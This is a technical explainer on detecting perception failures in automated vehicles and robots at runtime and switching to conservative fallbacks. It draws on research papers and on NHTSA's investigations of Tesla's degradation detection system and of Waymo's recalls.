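# Detecting perception failure at runtime and falling back to conservative behavior

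## How a robot's perception fails and what a monitor and a fallback do

Robots and automated vehicles act on estimates of where they are and what surrounds them. A perception system, meaning the sensors and the software that interprets their signals, produces these estimates. They are always slightly wrong. Sometimes they are badly wrong, and often nothing in the output shows it. For example, if the system misses a pedestrian, the data shows an empty patch of road, just as it would if nobody were there. Runtime monitoring is the part of safety engineering that tries to catch such failures while the machine is moving. A fallback is what the machine does once a monitor has caught one, such as slowing down, giving up some functions, stopping, landing, or calling a person.

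### From sensor to motion

These machines run a loop. Sensors record signals, perception software turns the signals into an estimate, a planner picks a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The machine moves, and the sensors record something new. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop in one line, which with slightly different letters reads:

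x(t+1) = f( x(t), g( p( x(t), e ) ) )

Here x(t) is the true state at step t (position, speed, distance to the car ahead), and e is the environment, such as fog or a low sun. The perception system is p, the planner and controller together are g, and the physics of the vehicle is f. While f acts on the true state, g receives only the output of p.

For example, an automated car might travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Its software processes data from all three sensors 10 times a second, so the car covers 2 m between frames. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, so a full stop takes 4 seconds and 40 m (v²/(2a) = 400/10).

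Suppose this car also has a safety filter, a small program between the planner and the brakes that overrides any command about to make a collision unavoidable. For a stationary obstacle at distance d, the filter computes a margin m = d − v²/(2a), the distance that would remain after a full stop. The planner keeps control while m is above zero. When m reaches zero, the filter brakes fully, and if d is accurate, the car stops just short of the obstacle. But if the perception system overestimates the distance by 10 m, the filter computes m = 0 when the obstacle is really 30 m away. The car then hits the obstacle at 10 m/s (because 20² − 2 × 5 × 30 = 100, and √100 = 10), even though everything after the perception system worked as designed.

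Control theorists call the general form of this filter a control barrier function. The function is positive in safe states, and the filter changes the planned command as little as possible while keeping the function from falling below zero. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) put a standard version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and sent it past two obstacles using only its own running estimate of how far it had walked. That estimate fell up to 18% short of the true distance, and the researchers added a 15 cm sideways error. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials. In their simulations, a quadrotor drone with the same kind of filter broke a safety limit in 0.1% of 1,000 runs when estimation errors were small, and in 17.7% when the errors could be three times as large.

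Designers can build in an allowance for error. Dean, Taylor, Cosner and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tightened the safety condition enough to cover a bounded error in the estimate. Rober and colleagues trained a network to set the size of the allowance, and with it the Go2 got through all ten trials. Miao and colleagues tested a different method on a simulated cruise control that uses one neural network to find vehicles and another to find lanes. Before driving, they learned from data which true states might have produced each output of the perception system. During driving, the car acted on the riskiest of those states. The correction prevented a safety violation in 33 of the 45 scenarios that had previously ended in one, and the corrected drives took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers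 attributed the other 12 to cases where the learned set did not fully cover the real errors.

Those 12 cases show that every such allowance depends on knowing how large the error can get. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) starts from the problem that the 2020 method protects against errors within a fixed bound, while a learned model's real error is an unknown function of the state. Always assuming an enormous error doesn't solve the problem either. If the car had to allow for distance errors of 40 m, it would start braking for every stationary object 80 m ahead. In the simulations by Rober and colleagues, filters that required one command to be safe for every possible position sometimes could not settle on a side to pass, and the run timed out in front of the obstacle.

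Perception error is any difference between the true state and the estimated one, including missed or invented objects. A perception fault is an error larger than the rest of the system can tolerate. If the system allows for 10 m of error in distance, overestimating a distance by 6 m is an error but not a fault. Never detecting a stopped truck is a fault.

### Where the errors come from

Some faults, such as dirt on a lens or a frozen video frame, start in the sensor or in the cables and software behind it. In May 2021, 54 seconds into its sixth flight on Mars, NASA's Ingenuity helicopter lost one picture from its navigation camera. According to NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, the bigger problem was that every later picture arrived with the wrong timestamp. Ingenuity's software predicts where rocks and sand ripples should appear at the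 moment of each picture, then uses the mismatch to correct its estimates of position, velocity and tilt. Because the timestamps were wrong, it corrected errors that did not exist, up to 30 times a second, and the helicopter rocked by more than 20 degrees.

Perception can also fail when a working sensor's view is obscured. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, which relies on cameras alone and needs a supervising driver. When NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, it cited four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The number of crashes had reached nine by March 2026, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

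A model can also encounter objects that fit none of the categories it learned. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes whose categories do not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model can only assign the dog's pixels to a wrong category. On real roads, the cause of a failure is seldom this clear. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its software in 2025 after 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the company attributed the collisions to how its system detected or responded to the objects, without separating the two.

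Models also get familiar things wrong, and this may be the least appreciated cause of perception failure. Ferreira and colleagues reported that the leading image classifier on ImageNet, a standard test of everyday photographs, was right close to 91% of the time. It misclassified the rest even though they came from the same source as its training data. Any statistical model makes some errors like these, without fog or a strange object to cause them.

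The last cause is a deliberate attack, in which someone alters an object so that a model misreads it with high confidence. For example, an attacker can paint black lines on the road that a lane-finding network mistakes for lane markings.

The remedy depends on the cause of the failure. A second camera helps when a lens is blocked, but not when the model has no category for the dog, because a second copy of the model would lack that category too. Ferreira and colleagues advise against responding to a novel object in a way that depends on getting a better answer later. They also warn that attacks are likely to fool general-purpose monitors, so a designer who expects attacks needs a detector built specifically for them.

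### The monitor, the fallback and four outcomes

A monitor runs alongside the perception system and raises an alarm when the system's output looks unreliable. It typically reduces each input to one number, the anomaly score, and compares that number with a threshold. It has to do this without the correct answer, which isn't available while the car is driving.

Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, sort monitors by where they look:

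- **Inputs.** The monitor examines the raw image or lidar scan before the network processes it, and can flag a picture that is nearly all white from glare.
- **Internal activations.** These are the numbers a neural network computes on its way from input to output. A monitor can record their usual range during training and raise an alarm when they leave it.
- **Outputs.** The monitor examines the finished estimate, for example how confident the network is.

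Input monitors detect obvious anomalies well but subtle ones poorly. Monitoring activations can take a lot of computing power, and output monitors are less reliable because neural networks tend to be confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every risk. The evidence is also weaker than the number of published methods suggests. Of the 16 methods in their overview, six included MNIST in their test data, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from road scenes. A car's perception system is also a chain of many modules, and *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) defines the problem for the whole chain as detecting that something is wrong and identifying which part is at fault.

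At any moment, a perception fault is either present or absent, and the monitor either raises an alarm or does not, which gives four outcomes.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Perception fault** | Correct alarm | Silent failure |
| **No perception fault** | False alarm | Correct silence |

A silent failure leaves the car driving at full speed on a wrong estimate. A false alarm makes the car slow or stop unnecessarily, which reduces availability (the share of time the system delivers its normal service) and on a fast road can put the car in the way of traffic behind it. A more sensitive monitor catches more faults but also raises more false alarms.

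The table leaves out time, so a late alert still counts as a correct alarm. Tesla's cars already carried a monitor, which the company calls a degradation detection system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. At 20 m/s with a 40 m stopping distance, an alarm one second before impact leaves 20 m, and full braking over that distance slows the car only to about 14 m/s. Tesla's analysis found that a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes. The case is still open. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognizing it, the alert to the driver and the system switching itself off. It also asked which conditions the system cannot recognize.

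An alarm must also trigger a strong enough response. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads when flood risk was elevated.

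Before Ingenuity's sixth flight, its engineers had decided that the helicopter would ignore its camera in the last phase of descent and rely on its motion sensors alone, to keep the landing smooth. On that flight, the design also served as an unplanned fallback. Once the software stopped using the mistimed pictures, the rocking ended, and the helicopter touched down about 5 m from its target. No monitor had detected a problem. The software switched because the helicopter had reached the last phase of descent. For most of the leg before the switch, generous stability margins kept the helicopter in the air.

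### Why testing beforehand is not enough

Runtime monitors are useful mainly because tests can't cover everything a robot will meet. Ferreira and colleagues list the reasons. A learned model has no written specification, so nobody can say exactly which situations it can handle. Its reasoning is hard to trace, there are far too many possible images to check, and its confidence scores don't reliably show when it is wrong. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) add in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that developers usually split one dataset into a training part and a test part, so a good score predicts good performance only in a world that resembles the dataset.

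Failures that tests missed keep appearing on the road. Waymo's fifth-generation driving system had been in production since March 2022. On two days in April 2026, cars using it drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the recall that followed, which covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo attributed the problem to failing to recognize the construction zone and to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Only the first is a perception failure, so even a perfect perception monitor would not have addressed the second. Part of the remedy is a simple fallback in which the cars slow down when they detect that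 they *may* be in a construction zone.

Testing is still necessary. Monitors are software too, and many are learned from data with the same gaps as the perception system's. When Ferreira and colleagues compared several published monitors in earlier work, some did much worse than their original papers had reported. A monitor therefore needs its own tests that count both silent failures and false alarms.

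An engineer adding a monitor and a fallback to the car would start by deciding how much error is too much and how quickly the monitor must catch it. The engineer would also decide whether the monitor should detect conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD) for which the car was built, inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD), or any input on which this particular model is wrong (out-of-model-scope, or OMS). The next step is to choose detectors, which may check the sensor and its input, predict errors with a second model, use the network's own confidence, or compare camera, lidar and radar with one another. The engineer then sets the alarm threshold and tests whether the monitor makes the car safer. After that, the engineer decides whether the car should slow down, restrict what it does or stop, and how to keep a safe option available at every moment. Drones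 and legged robots need separate treatment because they cannot simply stop, and so does any design that hands control to a driver or asks a remote operator for help.

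## Deciding how much error is too much and how fast it must be caught

Before choosing a monitor for the car, an engineer has to decide how much error in the perception system's estimate is acceptable, and how many seconds the car may take to react to a larger error. Both limits depend on the car's speed, how hard it can brake, how far it can see and its task. They can't be determined from a neural network's test scores.

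### The tolerated-error set

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, express the limit as a set of acceptable errors. The error at step t is the true state minus the estimated state:

e(t) = x(t) − x̂(t)

The designer chooses a set E of acceptable errors that contains zero. The estimate counts as reliable while its error e(t) is in E, and any error outside E is a perception fault, however far outside.

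The error usually has several components, such as distance ahead and distance to the side. Sinha and colleagues use a rule that, in its simplest form, multiplies each component by a weight and requires the largest result to stay within a bound. Suppose the car can tolerate 10 m of error in the distance to an obstacle but only 0.5 m sideways. The weights could then be 1 and 20, with a bound of 10. An estimate 6 m off in distance and 0.3 m off sideways scores 6 on both components, so it passes. An estimate 2 m off in distance and 0.8 m off sideways scores 16 on the sideways component, which exceeds the bound, so it counts as a fault. A sideways error of 0.8 m is enough to make a cyclist in the car's path appear to be beside it.

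The researchers' example is an aircraft taxiing down a runway in a simulator. A neural network, trained on images from clear mornings, estimates how far the aircraft is from the centerline and which way it is pointing. In each of 20 runs, the weather started clear and rain began after 20 seconds. The network always made some error in clear weather, but the errors were small enough for the steering to handle, so a monitor that triggered on any error would have stopped the aircraft unnecessarily. When the rain began, the errors grew immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

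The planner and controller have to handle every error inside E, and the monitor has to catch every error outside it. A wider E therefore leaves the monitor fewer errors to catch and the planner more to handle. Suppose the car needs 40 m to stop. If it tolerates 2 m of error in distance, it has to begin full braking for a stationary obstacle when the estimated distance is 42 m. If it tolerates 10 m, it has to begin at 50 m. It has to brake this early even when the estimate is good, which is the great majority of the time.

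A narrow set allows more normal driving but triggers the fallback more often. As an invented example, suppose the distance error exceeds 2 m in one frame out of 100, and 10 m in one frame out of 10,000. At 10 frames a second, a perfect monitor would raise an alarm every 10 seconds on average with the 2 m limit, and about every 17 minutes with the 10 m limit. Even the longer interval is far too short if each alarm makes the car pull over on a highway. If no size of set gives an acceptable mix of caution and interruptions, the perception system has to improve.

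Sinha and colleagues assume a symmetric set, which treats an obstacle estimated 10 m too far away the same as one estimated 10 m too close. For braking, however, overestimating the distance can cause a crash, while underestimating it makes the car brake early. An engineer working only on braking might accept underestimates of up to 15 m but overestimates of no more than 3 m.

### Which errors matter to the task

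Suppose the car's detector misses two pedestrians, both 35 m ahead. One is standing in the car's lane, and the other is on a footpath behind a long fence. A standard accuracy score penalizes both misses equally. But missing the first pedestrian leads to a collision, while detecting the second would not change the car's steering or braking.

This suggests a test on recorded drives where people have labeled what was really there. An engineer gives the planner the true scene and sees whether its command changes. If it does, the engineer checks whether the car's original command would still have been safe. The answer depends on details that the detector's score doesn't measure. Without the fence, for example, a person 5 m to the side who runs toward the road at 3 m/s reaches the lane in about 1.7 seconds, almost exactly when the car arrives, so missing the person on the footpath matters a great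 deal.

The task also determines how precise a detection has to be. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. The aircraft calculates its position from where the runway appears, so a badly placed box around the runway gives a wrong position. Developers usually accept a detected box if its overlap with the true box (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) is at least 0.5. Dario and colleagues required 0.7. If the two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways, a limit of 0.5 allows a shift of a third of the box's width, and 0.7 allows about 18%. The stricter limit therefore counts some of the network's detections as errors that the usual limit would accept.

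They also counted a whole image as wrong if it contained a single missed or invented runway. This rule is reasonable when there is only one runway to find, but on a busy street it would count a frame as wrong for missing one person behind a fence.

### Unusual conditions, unusual inputs and wrong answers

A monitor cannot compute e(t) without the true state, so it has to detect something else. Engineers often confuse three possible targets: conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), inputs unlike the training data (OOD), and inputs that the model gets wrong (OMS).

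An ODD can be very specific. In the landing study, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of its line to either side, in clear daylight, with the whole runway in view. Any of the three targets can occur without the other two, as in these invented cases for the car:

| Situation | Inside the ODD? | Like the training data? | Model correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
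| A car approved only for city streets turns onto a highway on a clear day. Its training data included highways, and it detects everything. | No | Yes | Yes |
| A person in an inflatable dinosaur costume crosses a city street. The detector reports a pedestrian at the right distance. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A person in an ordinary coat crosses the same street in daylight. The detector misses them. | Yes | Yes | No |

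Similar cases occur in real datasets. Dario and colleagues checked the 12,212 training images in a public runway collection against their ODD, found that only 7,868 (64%) were inside it, and removed the rest. Had the network been trained on the full collection, images like the removed ones would have been in-distribution for it, even though the system was not supposed to operate in those conditions.

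*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of the other two from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The researchers brightened the pictures in steps. At the highest step, the network's accuracy was 37.9%, down from 93.7%, but it still recognized a washed-out cat. It also misclassified an unaltered picture of a frog.

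Guérin and colleagues argue that catching wrong answers is the real goal, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for it. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A perfect monitor would raise an alarm for every input outside D and for no others. Two networks trained on the same pictures can make different mistakes, so each has its own scope and needs its own monitor. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs have no such clear boundary. At the first step of added brightness, the network still got 80.4% of the pictures right, and it is unclear whether the brightened pictures are OOD. In the experiments, good OOD scores could give a false impression of safety.

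The formula suits categories such as "cat" and "frog," where an answer is either right or wrong. An estimated distance is never exactly right, so for the car the equals sign has to be replaced with "differs by an amount inside E." An OMS input is then close to a perception fault, but not identical, because OMS describes one model and a perception fault describes the estimate that the whole system passes on. If the camera network misses a pedestrian and the lidar finds them, the input was outside the camera model's scope, but the car may have no perception fault.

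Even if wrong answers are what matter, monitoring other things is useful, because "raise an alarm when the model is wrong" states a goal without giving a way to reach it. Rules about the ODD are much easier to check. A program can compare the aircraft's position with fixed limits before the network runs, and engineers can verify and certify such a program. Dario and colleagues therefore use all three kinds of monitor in sequence.

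However, a system can enforce an ODD rule only as well as it can measure the conditions the rule covers. The landing study's ODD excluded fog and rain, but its ODD monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude because the image collection didn't record the weather. When the researchers added artificial fog to the images, that monitor couldn't detect it, which left detection to the other two. A car whose manual excludes dense fog has the same problem unless something on board can measure visibility.

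The labels can also mislead readers because researchers define them differently. Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for a monitor that examines just the input and related data. They classify anything that uses the network's internal activations or outputs as an OMS monitor, because an anomaly there could come from a strange input or from the network misreading an ordinary one. By their definition, many published "OOD detectors" are OMS monitors. Guérin and colleagues treat OOD and OMS as two ways of scoring a monitor, regardless of how it works. An engineer choosing a detector should check which inputs its developers counted as successes, since the engineer can't tell from the name.

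### The time budget

Suppose the car's last reliable frame showed 80 m of empty road, and the perception system failed immediately afterward. The car keeps going at speed v until something reacts, then brakes with deceleration a. If the total delay is T, it travels vT before braking and v²/(2a) while braking. To stop within the road it last saw to be clear, its sensing range R has to cover both:

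R ≥ vT + v²/(2a)

Rearranging gives the longest delay the car can afford:

T ≤ R/v − v/(2a)

With R = 80 m, v = 20 m/s and a = 5 m/s², this is 4 − 2 = 2 seconds. Those 2 seconds have to cover detecting the fault, deciding what to do and getting the brakes to act. At 10 frames a second, a monitor that waits for five bad frames in a row, to avoid reacting to a single glitch, uses about half a second. If the software then needs 0.3 seconds to choose a response and the brakes need 0.4 seconds to take hold, 0.8 seconds remain.

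The budget shrinks quickly when conditions change:

| Sensing range | Speed | Deceleration | Stopping distance | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s |
| 80 m | 25 m/s | 5 m/s² | 62.5 m | 0.7 s |
| 80 m | 20 m/s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 66.7 m | 0.7 s |
| 50 m | 20 m/s | 5 m/s² | 40 m | 0.5 s |
| 50 m | 15 m/s | 5 m/s² | 22.5 m | 1.8 s |

Driving a quarter faster cuts the time available to catch a failure by about two thirds. Fog is especially difficult because it shortens the sensing range and makes the perception system more likely to fail. If the range falls to 40 m, the car at 20 m/s can only just stop even if the alarm is instant. To have 2 seconds again, it would have to slow to about 12 m/s before the failure.

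Tolerating a larger error leaves less time to catch a failure. If the true distance may be 10 m shorter than the estimate, the car can count on only 70 m of its 80 m range, and the 2 seconds become 1.5. An engineer who widens E to get fewer alarms therefore has to use a faster monitor or make the car drive more slowly.

The formula also assumes that the clear stretch stays clear. A pedestrian can step into it, or an oncoming car can take up part of it, so 2 seconds is an upper limit. If a person has to brake, T also includes the time they take to notice the alert and respond.

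### The investigation of Tesla's monitor

The investigation of Tesla by NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, is the most detailed public account of a monitor that reacted too late or not at all. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021 and stopped combining it with cameras, it developed the monitor, called the degradation detection system, and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. A fatal crash occurred on November 28, 2023. Tesla filed its crash report in June 2024 and, according to NHTSA, began developing an update to the monitor the next day.

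In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. It described the suspected defect broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then it was describing the defect more narrowly, as a failure of the degradation detection system itself to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

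Besides the pedestrian's death, one of the nine crashes caused an injury. In each crash identified through Tesla's responses, the car had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In the terms used above, the perception faults were serious, and the monitor either gave no alert or exceeded its time budget.

Tesla concluded that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes, not that it would have prevented them. Even the improved version might not have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA is concerned about both versions and is looking at six more recent incidents.

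We can't tell from nine crashes how often the monitor fails, because there is no public count of how often it gave a timely warning in poor visibility. NHTSA also believes crashes may have been under-reported, because Tesla said that gaps in its data and labeling prevented it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes.

The intervals that NHTSA asked about in its July 2026 letter correspond closely to the parts of the time budget:

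| Interval NHTSA asked about | What it measures |
|---|---|
| From an obstruction coming into view to the system recognizing it | Detection delay |
| From recognition to the decision to keep driving or disengage | Decision time |
| From first detection to the alert | How long the driver remains unaware |
| From the alert to the system disengaging | The driver's time to take over |

NHTSA also asked whether the car brakes, slows or steers when or before it disengages. For each crash, it requested the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the speed at impact. It also asked for the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which would give R for each condition. With those answers and a braking rate, an outsider could do the same budget calculation for a Tesla as for the car in the example.

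Other questions concern what the monitor is supposed to catch. NHTSA calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common, so a detector built to find rare inputs might well treat them as familiar and not flag them. The agency asked how many examples of these conditions were in the data Tesla used to train and test the monitor. It also listed public statements about the system and asked whether they were accurate. One was a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions." Taken literally, this means the ODD has no weather limits, so an ODD monitor would have no weather to flag.

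The letter also covers false alarms. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes affected how many real problems the system missed. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A quieter alert annoys people less when it is wrong, but if a driver takes an extra second to notice it, the example car travels another 20 m.

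The public has so far learned little from Tesla's answers. NHTSA sent its first questions in November 2024, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01*. The following month, in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its initial response secret permanently, arguing that disclosing them would help competitors. A later response is entirely confidential, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

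The July 2026 questions were due on August 12. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time on eight of them, including those about individual crashes and false alarms. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those eight to September 23 but kept the August deadline for the question about the intervals. As of early December 2026, no recall, decision to close the case, or public version of Tesla's reply had been found.

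## Checking the sensor and its input for unfamiliar conditions

Glare, fog and dirt change the sensor data, so a monitor can look for them before a neural network interprets the data. The fastest checks take a small fraction of the 0.1 seconds between frames. Slower checks compare each image with the network's training data to find unfamiliar input from a working sensor.

### Sensor health checks

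| Check | How it works | Catches | Misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | Compare each frame's time and number with the previous frame's | Lost, late or out-of-order frames | A constant error in every timestamp |
| Frozen frames | Compare the pixels with the previous frame's | A camera that keeps sending one picture | A camera that repeats a short loop |
| Exposure | Count the pixels that are fully white or black | Glare that fills the view | Glare over a small area |
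| Blur | Measure brightness differences between neighboring pixels | An unfocused or covered lens | Blur in one spot; a blank wall can look blurred |
| Lens soiling | Use a small trained network to find dirty areas | Mud and dust | Thin films of water or ice |
| Lidar returns | Count the laser pulses that come back | Dense fog, heavy spray, a blocked sensor | Light fog; an open field also returns few pulses |

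A constant timestamp error is easy to overlook because the intervals between frames stay normal. At 20 m/s, an error of 0.1 seconds puts every stationary object 2 m from its true position. Late results cause the same kind of error, so the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also lists data flow and the model's running time among the things to monitor.

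The exposure and blur checks usually summarize the whole image, and a pedestrian takes up very little of it. Suppose the camera's images are 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, and a person 35 m away appears 50 pixels tall and 15 wide. That person covers 0.04% of the image. Glare could hide them without noticeably changing the share of white pixels.

*Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026) describes a detector for surveillance cameras that raises an alarm when an image suddenly loses most of its texture or changes sharply in brightness. The paper excludes from its scope subtle local blockage, some loss of focus, and any camera movement that leaves the image's overall statistics unchanged. It also warns that exposure control and large objects in the foreground can change an image just as abruptly. Both often occur in driving, for example when a car enters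 a tunnel or a bus passes.

Dirt on the lens needs its own detector. The front camera usually sits behind the windshield, but the cameras that cover the car's surroundings are exposed. *WoodScape* (2019), a collection of wide-angle driving images, separates opaque soiling, usually mud or dust, from transparent soiling such as water and ice. Transparent soiling can be harder to detect because the background partly shows through, according to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). Training data is also hard to collect, since a car on the road can't photograph the same scene through both a dirty lens and a clean one. Researchers at the parts supplier Valeo therefore generated artificial dirt, according to the survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021).

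It helps to know which parts of a camera's image are dirty. *SoilingNet* (2019) points out that perception may still work in the clean parts, so the car may not need the simplest response, which is to switch off every algorithm that uses the camera. *TiledSoilingNet* (2020) divides the image into tiles and estimates how much of each one is dirty, which takes less computing than labeling every pixel. Mud over the lane ahead is much more serious than the same amount covering only sky, when the car can run its lens washer and carry on.

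Counting lidar returns from a strip of flat road 30 to 40 m ahead is a better check than counting all returns. The road count should stay fairly steady, while the total depends on what surfaces are in range. If the road count drops from its usual 400 to 150 (invented numbers), fog may be scattering the pulses. But wet asphalt also lowers the count by reflecting pulses away from the sensor, so a low count after rain doesn't prove that the lidar would miss a car.

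### Learned detectors of unfamiliar input

A sensor can pass all these checks while recording something absent from the network's training data. To detect this, engineers model ordinary input and score each new input by how poorly it fits the model.

One such model is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from the list. It learns to do this on ordinary images, with no labels. Because the list is too short to hold every detail, the autoencoder has to rely on patterns that were common in training, and it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. The anomaly score is the total squared difference between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones:

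s(x) = Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

Running it requires one extra network pass per frame. Its main weakness is that it treats all pixels alike, so a row of leafy trees can produce a large error while a small piece of metal on smooth asphalt adds almost nothing.

*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) describes an early demonstration on a robot that steered by camera. In familiar surroundings, its neural network let it travel 50% faster than a cautious baseline method. When an autoencoder marked an image as novel, the robot went back to the cautious behavior and could collect images of the new place for later training. A false alarm therefore slowed the robot somewhat but didn't end the trip.

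Most of the newer detectors compare features instead of pixels. Features are a network's internal activations, and they reflect things like shapes and surfaces more than the brightness of single pixels. The simplest way to use them is to measure how far a new image's features z lie from the average μ of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how the features normally vary together:

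D(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose there are only two features, one that responds to lane markings and one that responds to asphalt. Both average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because roads usually have both. An image with features (2, 2) has strong markings and a lot of asphalt, while an image with features (2, −2) has strong markings and hardly any asphalt. Both images are at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3, because only the second image has an unusual combination of features.

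With 1,024 features, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, and the formula requires more than 1,024 training images. Each new image takes about a million multiplications, far fewer than the network uses to produce the features. The formula also assumes that ordinary images form a single cloud. If the training data contains city streets and empty highways, the average may lie between them and resemble neither. A Gaussian mixture, which fits several clouds, reduces this problem.

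Nearest-neighbor detectors avoid the average altogether. They store the features of the training images and look for the one most like the new image. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe a monitor called AESOP that uses the angle between feature lists:

s(z) = −max over stored images i of cos(z, zᵢ)

A score of −1 means that a stored image's feature vector points in exactly the same direction as the current image's. Storing 100,000 images with 1,024 features each takes about 400 megabytes, and a full search takes about 100 million multiplications per frame. The variety of the stored images matters more than their number, so ten thousand frames of the same highway would add little. In AESOP's tests, accuracy rose steadily as the stored examples covered more kinds of object and situation, but extra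 random examples helped less and less.

Box checks raise an alarm when a neuron's activation leaves its usual range, and they need the least computation of all these checks. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a 2019 version by Henzinger and colleagues that makes one pass through the training data to record each neuron's lowest and highest values, then makes two comparisons per neuron for each new image. But if both features in the two-feature example ranged from −3 to 3 in training, the strange image at (2, −2) would pass. One extreme training image can also widen a range so much that the check catches very little. A related method, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to Cheng and colleagues, stores which neurons were active together and counts how many differ in a new image.

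No single detector works best on every kind of unfamiliar input. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 detectors on a network trained to read handwritten digits. It used AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On digits with inverted colors, the Mahalanobis detector scored 1.00 and the nearest-neighbor detector scored 0, meaning it ranked every inverted digit as more familiar than the normal ones. On digits with raised contrast instead, both did slightly worse than guessing. Results on digits are weak evidence about roads, but an engineer who expects fog needs to test the detector on fog.

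### Detectors built on large pretrained models

A car's perception network may compute features that don't capture what is strange about a scene. Keser, Orhan and colleagues instead used features from four large vision models that other groups had trained on broad collections of images (*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, 2025). They modeled the distribution of these features for ordinary German street scenes, then tested whether other images stood out from it.

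The best combination used Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from text descriptions, with a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is a network that learns to reshape the cloud of training features into a standard bell curve, which makes it easy to calculate how unusual a new image is. The researchers set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured how many unfamiliar ones got through:

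| Unfamiliar condition | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Lost cargo and other obstacles on the road | 16% |
| Real night scenes | 2% |
| Real snow | 4% |
| Real fog | 8% |
| Real rain | 35% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 0% |

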